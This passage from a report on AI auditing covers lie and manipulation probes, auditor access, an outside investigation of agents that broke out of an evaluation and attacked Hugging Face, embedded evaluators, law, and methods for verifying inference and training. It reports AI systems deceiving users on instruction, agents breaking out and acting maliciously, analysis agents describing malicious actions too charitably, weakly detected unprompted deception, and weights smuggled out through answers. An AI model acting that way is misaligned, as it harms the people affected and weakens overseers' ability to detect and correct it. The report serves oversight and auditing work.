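The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

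With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Approved" is a plausible answer for either applicant. Averaged over all data amounts and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the numerical score behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the first. The layer in between added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details about the applicant that later layers discard.

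These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes with very little data. The probe also learned from about 1,050 other classifiers whose honest and false answers the researchers knew, and no auditor has a thousand frontier models to train a probe on. But an auditor with the weights would not need a probe for this task, because they could run the applicant's details through the model and compare the answers.

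### Detecting lies

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The researchers took transcripts in which a system prompt told the model to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about that statement. The probe saw the user's question and the model's reply, but not the system prompt.

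| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

*Averages over the four models. The first figure follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 from extra transcripts.*

A hundred transcripts with access to one hidden layer therefore worked slightly better than 3,000 without it. The paper concludes that access matters most, but a difference of 0.02 is small, and for this kind of lie an auditor could make up for most of the missing access with 30 times as much data. Collecting that data might be harder than getting access, because someone has to establish which replies are lies. Nearly all of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

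The value of access also varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model using the reply text alone. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on that test.

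If the probe's scores follow normal distributions of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies, an AUROC of 0.99 means catching about 98% of lies, and an AUROC of 0.67 means catching about 25%. Even at the higher AUROC, most flagged replies would be honest if lies were rare. With 100 lies in 10,000 replies, the probe would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 honest replies.

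More transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned features specific to their training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. A high score on lies a model was told to tell is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect a model deceiving people without being told to.

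### What "compute" means in this experiment

A larger probe rarely helped to detect manipulation. In the lie-detection audit, with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. The experiment did not test how much hardware auditors need.

The largest lie-detecting probe had 30,000 weights, while the largest model it was used on had 72 billion, 2.4 million times as many. A laptop can train a probe of that size, but running each transcript through the audited model to obtain the activations takes more computing power. In BF16, the largest model's weights take up 144 GB, too much for one 80 GB accelerator. Goyal and colleagues did not vary the number or type of accelerators, so their results don't show how an audit improves with more of them.

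AISI's cyber tests are better evidence on that question. When the audited model could use more tokens, the tests revealed skills that it had not shown with smaller token budgets.

### The case for seeing inside

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early and influential case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A test prompt shows only how a model responds to that prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, and so find weaknesses faster than by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals disappear, or study its activations for signs of behaviour that the tests did not trigger.

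Later experiments partly support this. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to an API, through which a program sends prompts and receives answers, did not. But the experiment compared very few teams, and it doesn't show how much the weights contributed without the training data. A 2026 study by Avi Parrack and colleagues found that deception detectors that use activations were only slightly better than those that use the text.

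The evidence for deeper model access is strongest where a model's answers may be false or incomplete. It is weaker for general lie detection, because detection methods still fail on unfamiliar lies.

### Why developers resist

Developers worry that giving auditors access could compromise the weights, trade secrets and users' privacy. Copying the weights to an auditor's server creates another place from which they could be stolen. Auditors who work inside a company may learn how it trains its models and later join a competitor. Logs and transcripts can contain customers' private information.

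Even limited access carries these risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary query access to work out details of a model's design, extract training data or train a competing model. Deeper access increases these risks by an amount that depends on the safeguards.

Auditors have developed some safeguards for confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group inside the organisation may see. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

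Confidentiality rules can protect a developer's secrets from competitors, but they don't determine what the auditor may publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, information a developer considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, an account of how a model learned to cheat might help competitors as well as the public.

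### Access depends on who runs the machines

A model's activations exist only while an accelerator is processing text, and serving software normally discards most of them. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the lie-detection audit, has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Saving these at two bytes per number takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 13 GB for a 10,000-token answer whose text takes up about 50 KB. An auditor who wants the activations must therefore control the machine that runs the model or persuade its operator to save them.

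There are three main ways to arrange an audit.

| | Tests through an API | Weights on the auditor's machines | Auditor on the developer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the accelerators | Developer | Auditor | Developer |
| Reading activations | Rarely possible | Possible | Possible with permission |
| Retraining the model | Only if the developer offers it | Possible | Possible with permission |
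| Main risk for the developer | People copying the model's abilities | Theft of the weights | Leaks of trade secrets |
| Main problem for the auditor | Not knowing exactly what ran | Cost and technical work | Dependence on the developer |

An API is enough for a fairness audit, and usually for measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Holding the weights gives the auditor the most freedom, but running the largest models takes one or two servers of high-end accelerators. In practice, this option is mostly limited to open-weight models. For a closed model, the auditor can avoid paying for hardware and making an extra copy of the weights by working on the developer's machines. However, the developer can then decide which models, data and logs the auditor sees, and how quickly the auditor can work.

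Goyal and colleagues' results suggest a compromise. Their probes used only a summary of the 13 GB of activations. For each layer they examined, the researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. A developer could return a summary of that size through an API without sharing the weights. It could also run the auditor's probe itself and return only the verdicts, which would reveal even less. In both cases, the auditor would have to trust that the developer had used the right model and input.

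### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what an outside team can do on a developer's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the team worked. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

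OpenAI originally invited the team for two days, from 29 to 31 July, then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. During the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI added a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. The team checked this collection by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, but most of the transcripts were missing a little, so they captured only slightly more than 90% of that activity.

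The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read. That sum would rent 700 to 1,400 accelerators for six days at $2 to $4 per accelerator per hour. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which the team found very helpful.

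Computing power therefore made the investigation possible but didn't make the analysis reliable. The team used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out.

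More computing power could not have helped the investigators examine the main model in the attack, an internal research model, because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

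OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it used that right. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out. They also admit that, while editing, they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but auditors face this pressure whenever developers can choose whether to give them access.

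METR had asked for more in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies for longer periods. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies said that evaluators should control their own findings.

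The proposed terms were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Other evaluators start with less access and need Anthropic's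 approval to publish.

These terms are unusually broad, but they fall short of full white-box access as Brundage and colleagues define it, because that includes the architecture. An evaluator might not need the architecture to judge the company's safety procedures, but its omission could be serious for an audit that interprets activations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, each with a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to resources such as saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment.

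| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Checking whether models try to undermine safety controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
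| Goodfire | Studying model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI provides the computing power for Apollo's tests and can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

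Critics argue this isn't the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves team members in many cases and chooses which staff Apollo can interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

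The criticism of the promise is fair, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. But even a limited arrangement can uncover real problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Financial ties to a developer can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

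### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how far an audit relies on the developer's word. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They set this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither this level nor AAL-3 is feasible yet.

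METR's access at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2 in the range of information it covers. Apollo's access at OpenAI depends more on the company's cooperation, because OpenAI selects the models and must confirm employees' statements unless Apollo finds other evidence.

The proposal also includes continuous monitoring, since a change to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit out of date within days. It recommends an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to supervise them, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between industry and audit work.

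### What the law requires

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. The strongest legal right to examine a general-purpose model comes from the European Union's AI Act, but it belongs to the European Commission, not to independent auditors in general. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses.

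The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act covers resources more fully. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, and to give those evaluators adequate access, time and other resources.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Lawmakers can therefore make such access compulsory, though this law covers platforms and not AI models as such.

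American rules are weaker or narrower.

| Measure | Status | What it means for audits |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools |
| California SB 53 | In force | Makes frontier developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but gives evaluators no right of access |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Covers children's safety on companion chatbots |
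| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 | Would require audits of frontier AI companies |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke out. Goyal and colleagues count SB 1119 among the recent laws that require audits or related assessments.

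The FRONTIER Act is not yet law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted by then, which leaves the accord as the main national commitment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia as signatories, and reports that evaluators still work without uniform rules and often from a weak negotiating position. OpenAI says its embedded assessments help fulfil the accord, so a company can currently meet the pledge largely on its own terms.

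Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. A hiring-bias audit like New York City's mainly needs data on enough decisions to compare groups. An audit for falsified evidence needs access to the model's internals or the ability to rerun the model. For an incident investigation like METR's, the rules would also have to cover time on site, interviews, logs and enough computing power to analyse those logs. A fixed requirement could still be wrong for some models, since the same lie detector improved more than twice as much with full access to Mistral's model as it did with full access to Gemma.

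## Can an auditor verify a computation run on someone else's hardware?

An auditor's findings apply only to the model the auditor tested. Suppose the auditor measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests while it runs in BF16 on the developer's machines. If the public later gets an FP4 version, or one with an extra system prompt or a faulty kernel, those figures no longer describe it. These differences can arise without dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites results from Moonshot AI in which some companies hosting Moonshot's Kimi K2 model matched the reference version's tool-calling behaviour by only 61 to 72%.

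An auditor can easily record which model they tested by computing a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It is much harder to show that those weights, in the same number format, produced the answers the public received.

### Recomputing the answers

The most direct check is to recompute a sample of the service's answers on a trusted machine. The auditor needs the model's weights and can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores for every token at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again token by token.

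If the two machines round differently, their results won't match exactly, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in several set-ups, then checked the text with a BF16 copy running in vLLM on one H200. For each token, they measured how far the operator's choice trailed the checker's, a gap that is zero when the two agree. The table gives the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of tokens exceeded.

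| What the operator ran | Honest or altered | 99th percentile of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 on one H200 | Honest | 0.00 |
| BF16 on four H200s | Honest | 0.10 |
| BF16 on an A100 | Honest | 0.61 |
| BF16 in Hugging Face's software | Honest | 2.26 |
| FP8 weights | Altered | 0.41 |
| FP8 KV cache | Altered | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | Altered | 1.35 |

On this measure, an auditor who accepts an honest run on an A100 will also accept FP8 weights on an H200, and one strict enough to catch the FP8 weights will wrongly accuse the honest operator who used the A100. Honest set-ups are much easier to tell apart from FP8 weights with Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, where every honest set-up had a value of 0.00 and FP8 weights had 0.24. Most of the largest models, however, use a mixture of experts.

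The researchers decided that the differences from Hugging Face's software were too large to count as noise, and left that software out of their main results. Another auditor could reasonably accept it, since it is a standard way to run the model. The parties to an audit therefore need to agree in advance which hardware and software count as the same service.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce several false alarms over many samples, so a single alarm is a reason to investigate further, not proof of a false claim.

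### Fingerprints of activations

The answer text is limited evidence of which model produced it, because two slightly different models often choose the same token. Their activations differ even when the token is the same, but storing activations takes a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 TB.

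TOPLOC, their method, keeps a small fingerprint instead:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the operator's software finds the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer.
2. It stores their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.
3. The auditor runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and finds its 128 largest values.
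4. The auditor compares the two sets. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than a set amount.

The method uses large values because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out, which leaves mostly rounding error.

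Ong and colleagues tested the method on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, mainly with three models of 8 to 10 billion weights.

| Difference between operator and auditor | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, the method made no errors in these tests. But the hardware tests used only 400 prompts per model, so the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a busy service could produce thousands of false alarms.

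The perfect score also comes from tests of mostly large changes. TOPLOC could distinguish BF16 from FP32 when the auditor checked in FP32, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16. They expect to separate these two formats reliably only if the operator and auditor use the same hardware and attention software. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. These gaps are serious for a safety audit because operators often have a financial reason to use FP8, and a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

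Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The operator and auditor use the same random matrix to compress each set of activations to a few numbers, then measure the distance between the results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fingerprint detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two to four tokens. An FP8 KV cache was harder to detect when the operator used an A100 and the auditor an H200. In that setup, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

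Both kinds of fingerprint show that a text and its activations are consistent with the model, but the auditor needs a separate check that the model's normal sampling process chose that text.

### Checking how the model chose each token

At temperatures above zero, software such as vLLM chooses a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the draw. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a second test, Token-DiFR:

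- total = token's score + temperature × random number
- gap = highest total on the auditor's machine − total for the operator's token

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the auditor's totals are 20.50 for "know", 20.45 for "have" and 10.00 for "bread". If the operator's answer contains "have", rounding could easily account for the gap of 0.05, but it is very unlikely to account for the gap of 10.5 if the answer contains "bread".

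More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, but more than 95% often matched in slightly altered runs too, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens. The following results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are AUROC scores restricted to false-alarm rates below 1% (0.5 is chance).

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
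| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's best-known result, an AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, averages over all false-alarm rates. An auditor who can tolerate few false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. In this test, which treated several honest set-ups as acceptable, the average gap never revealed the small change in temperature. The check was more sensitive when the auditor had the same type of GPU, parallelism and inference engine as the operator, and a few thousand tokens were then enough to detect the temperature change.

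In November 2025, the researchers tried the method on five public services hosting Llama 3.1 8B. They checked about 500,000 tokens from each service at temperature zero, so they didn't need the seeds. Groq's results were close to the BF16 reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled FP8, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can show that a service departs from the reference, but the auditor still has to find out why and whether it matters. Results at temperature zero also don't show what a service does at other temperatures.

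In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use recomputation to detect a compromised server that hides stolen weights in ordinary answers. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server recomputes a random sample. Staff investigate any mismatch that normal rounding is unlikely to explain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that this would slow such a theft at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200 days in their example. The false-alarm rate behind this estimate is uncertain because the paper gives it as 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction.

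This design depends on a tamper-evident log, an honest checking server and a secret choice of samples. A developer could meet these conditions internally to protect its own weights. For an independent audit, someone other than the developer would have to control the log and the sampling. Evaluators working inside a company might be able to control both without moving the weights off-site.

### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

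An auditor who can reproduce every rounding error no longer faces a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. Cankaya showed that the auditor doesn't need the same type of accelerator to do this, by writing software that imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor (CPU).

The emulator copies the number of products a tensor core adds at once and where it cuts off digits. For operations such as exponentials, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. The emulator also has to group additions as the GPU's kernels do. Cankaya could not work out how Nvidia's cuBLAS library picks its kernels, so the emulator uses a catalogue of the kernel cuBLAS picks for each matrix shape.

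Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers, and compared the results with those from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. Most tests covered one part of a layer, but Cankaya also checked a complete pass through the model. In the attention test on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched bit for bit.

To make such a check possible, the developer has to log the conditions that Cankaya found necessary for repeatable output: chip type, exact weights, parallelism, software versions and the batch size at each step. Cankaya proposes storing a hash of one set of numbers from the end of the computation, such as the last layer's output for the final token, instead of saving all the activations. Almost any change earlier in the computation would alter that hash, so the auditor can recompute it and check whether the two match.

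A CPU is far slower than a GPU, but the auditor needs to check only a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the developer's records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, then:

- probability of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in 1,000, almost regardless of the size of the service. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and records that average 6,000 tokens. The raw arithmetic for 3,200 such records would take about three large server CPUs a day. Emulation multiplies the work by at least ten, which raises the requirement to about 30 CPUs.

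Long texts take much more computation to check. On the same assumptions, checking 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each day would take more than 4,000 CPUs, not the "tens to hundreds" that Cankaya suggests. Matching GPUs would be better at that scale.

The emulator has not yet reproduced a mixture-of-experts model, though Cankaya found that Qwen's version needs no new kinds of arithmetic. The emulator covers only Nvidia's chips, and on the H100's generation, cuBLAS sometimes processes short texts with kernels that the emulator can't yet imitate. Kernels that use atomic additions would also prevent an exact match. The demonstration on a small model is convincing, but nobody has shown the method working on a frontier service.

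### Identifying the chip from its output

Rounding errors also carry information about the machine that made them. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise a service's chip and software. They asked a model for random words, collected the scores of the 256 most likely tokens at each step, and gave the classifier the separate parts of each score's floating-point representation.

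In most of their tests, which they call "white-box", the researchers knew which model the service was running, without looking inside it, and could run copies on other chips to train the classifier. An outsider could do the same with an open-weight model if the service returns enough token scores.

| What the classifier had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000 or L40S, with number format and attention kernel | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
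| L40 or A40 servers running SGLang, with format, kernel and parallelism | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Nvidia H100, AMD MI300X or Amazon Inferentia, with format | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |
| Number format of an unfamiliar language model | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

In the test with 18 possible answers, the classifier identified every BF16 set-up correctly, and all its errors involved FP16. It scored 100% in simpler tests where only one feature varied, such as whether the GPU was an A100 or an A6000.

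Accuracy was much lower when the researchers had no copy of the model and trained the classifier on other models. They report this "black-box" accuracy as up to three times chance, but those tests identified number formats, not chips. Accuracy for language models ranged from slightly below chance to about 2.4 times chance, and the higher scores came from image classifiers. The paper therefore provides little evidence that an outsider could identify the chip behind a closed model.

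Even with a known model, the classifier couldn't distinguish between two older Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti. The batch size also has to match, and an outside customer can't control it on a busy service. Chip identification works best as supporting evidence, for example when an operator says it uses a particular chip because of its security features.

### Secure hardware and closed models

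Recomputation requires the weights, which the developer of a closed model rarely hands over. Secure hardware offers a way to check what is running without revealing them. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software it has loaded:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others verify the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. That software can then hash the model's weights.
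3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, which shows that the statement is new.
4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software and model that passed the audit.

Confidential computing combines attestation with a protected area of the machine, whose contents the operator can't read or change while a program is running. Nvidia introduced it for its GPUs with the H100 generation. Users could also benefit directly, because the protected software can sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area.

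The accelerator still does its arithmetic at normal speed. Most of the extra time goes into encrypting data that enters or leaves the chip, so the slowdown should be small when a model does a lot of arithmetic on a short text. It is likely to be larger when the system often moves weights or KV caches between the accelerator and other memory. In both cases, attestation should add far less overhead than recomputing every answer.

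However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the way it protects its keys, and the security of the design. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, and the developer physically controls the machines. Attestation also only identifies the software, so someone must review it to confirm that it does what the developer claims. The auditor must also check that public requests go to the attested machines.

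### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which is a code that fixes them without disclosing them. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced that answer. The auditor can check the proof without the weights or an accelerator large enough to run the model.

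The main obstacle is speed. Karvonen and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that was tested on Llama 2 13B and took 986 seconds for one step and 803 seconds for another on each pass through the model. The two papers differ on whether the second step creates the proof or checks it. If those times applied to every token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the first step and over 18 for the second. An H100 can generate a token from the same model in about 8 milliseconds, so each step takes at least 100,000 times as long as inference. Karvonen and colleagues also cite ZKTorch, a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for the smaller Llama 2 7B.

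Ong and colleagues add that most of these systems must first translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic. The translation can make the model's answers worse, and it rules out fast engines such as vLLM. The proof covers the translated model, which may not behave exactly like the one the auditor tested on a GPU.

An auditor who receives a proof still has to trust that the proof system and its software are sound, and to confirm that the commitment refers to the weights that passed the audit. At these speeds, a developer might prove a few important passes through a small model, but not the daily traffic of a large service.

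### Checking a claimed training run

Developers also make claims about training, such as how much compute they used or which data they included. An auditor can start by checking whether the published figures agree with each other. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, for example, covered 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion FLOP each:

- total computation = 14.8 trillion × 250 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
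- computation per GPU = 3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.664 million GPU hours ≈ 386 trillion FLOP per second

This is 39% of the H800's peak BF16 speed, which matches one of the two figures DeepSeek reports. The agreement makes a careless error less likely, but all the numbers come from the same company.

Rerunning some of the intervals between checkpoints gives stronger evidence, because it links the weights to the stated data and code. The developer must provide hashes of every checkpoint, the code and the data in order before it knows which intervals the auditor will choose. If the auditor chooses them at random, the formula for checking inference records applies here. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor reruns 50. If 5% of the intervals are false, the auditor has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one interval is false, the chance of finding it is 5%. Random checks can therefore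 support a claim about the run as a whole, but they are weak evidence that a developer never trained briefly on a particular set of data.

For DeepSeek-V3, repeating 50 of 1,000 training intervals would take about 133,000 GPU hours, or about $270,000 at $2 an hour. The auditor would also need enough memory for a full training step, about 10.7 TB under the rule of 16 bytes per parameter. Few auditors have such a system, so most would probably have to use the developer's machines, and would then need a way to verify that computation too.

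Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover training, during which rounding differences grow. Some training kernels use nondeterministic atomic additions, including some in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya says developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. If the auditor's chips don't match the developer's, trial runs on hardware that hasn't been tampered with could show how much difference in results to accept.

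Cryptographic proofs are even less practical for training than for inference, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token and covers trillions of tokens. Attestation could record which training software ran on each machine with much less overhead, if the developer used hardware that supports it from the start.

All these methods check a run the developer has declared. They can't show that the developer had no other runs, because the auditor has no checkpoints to choose from for an undeclared run. To rule out undeclared runs, the auditor would have to account for all the developer's accelerators and what they were doing.

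## What do hardware choices mean for governing AI through computing power?

Governments that want to regulate AI need to attach their rules to something they can observe. Algorithms and training data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and somewhere to house them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the founding case for using this fact in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point to four features of compute:

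- Officials can detect it, because large data centres take up a lot of space and electricity.
- Governments can deny it to someone, which is impossible with a published algorithm.
- Anyone with the right records can count it, in chips or in FLOP.
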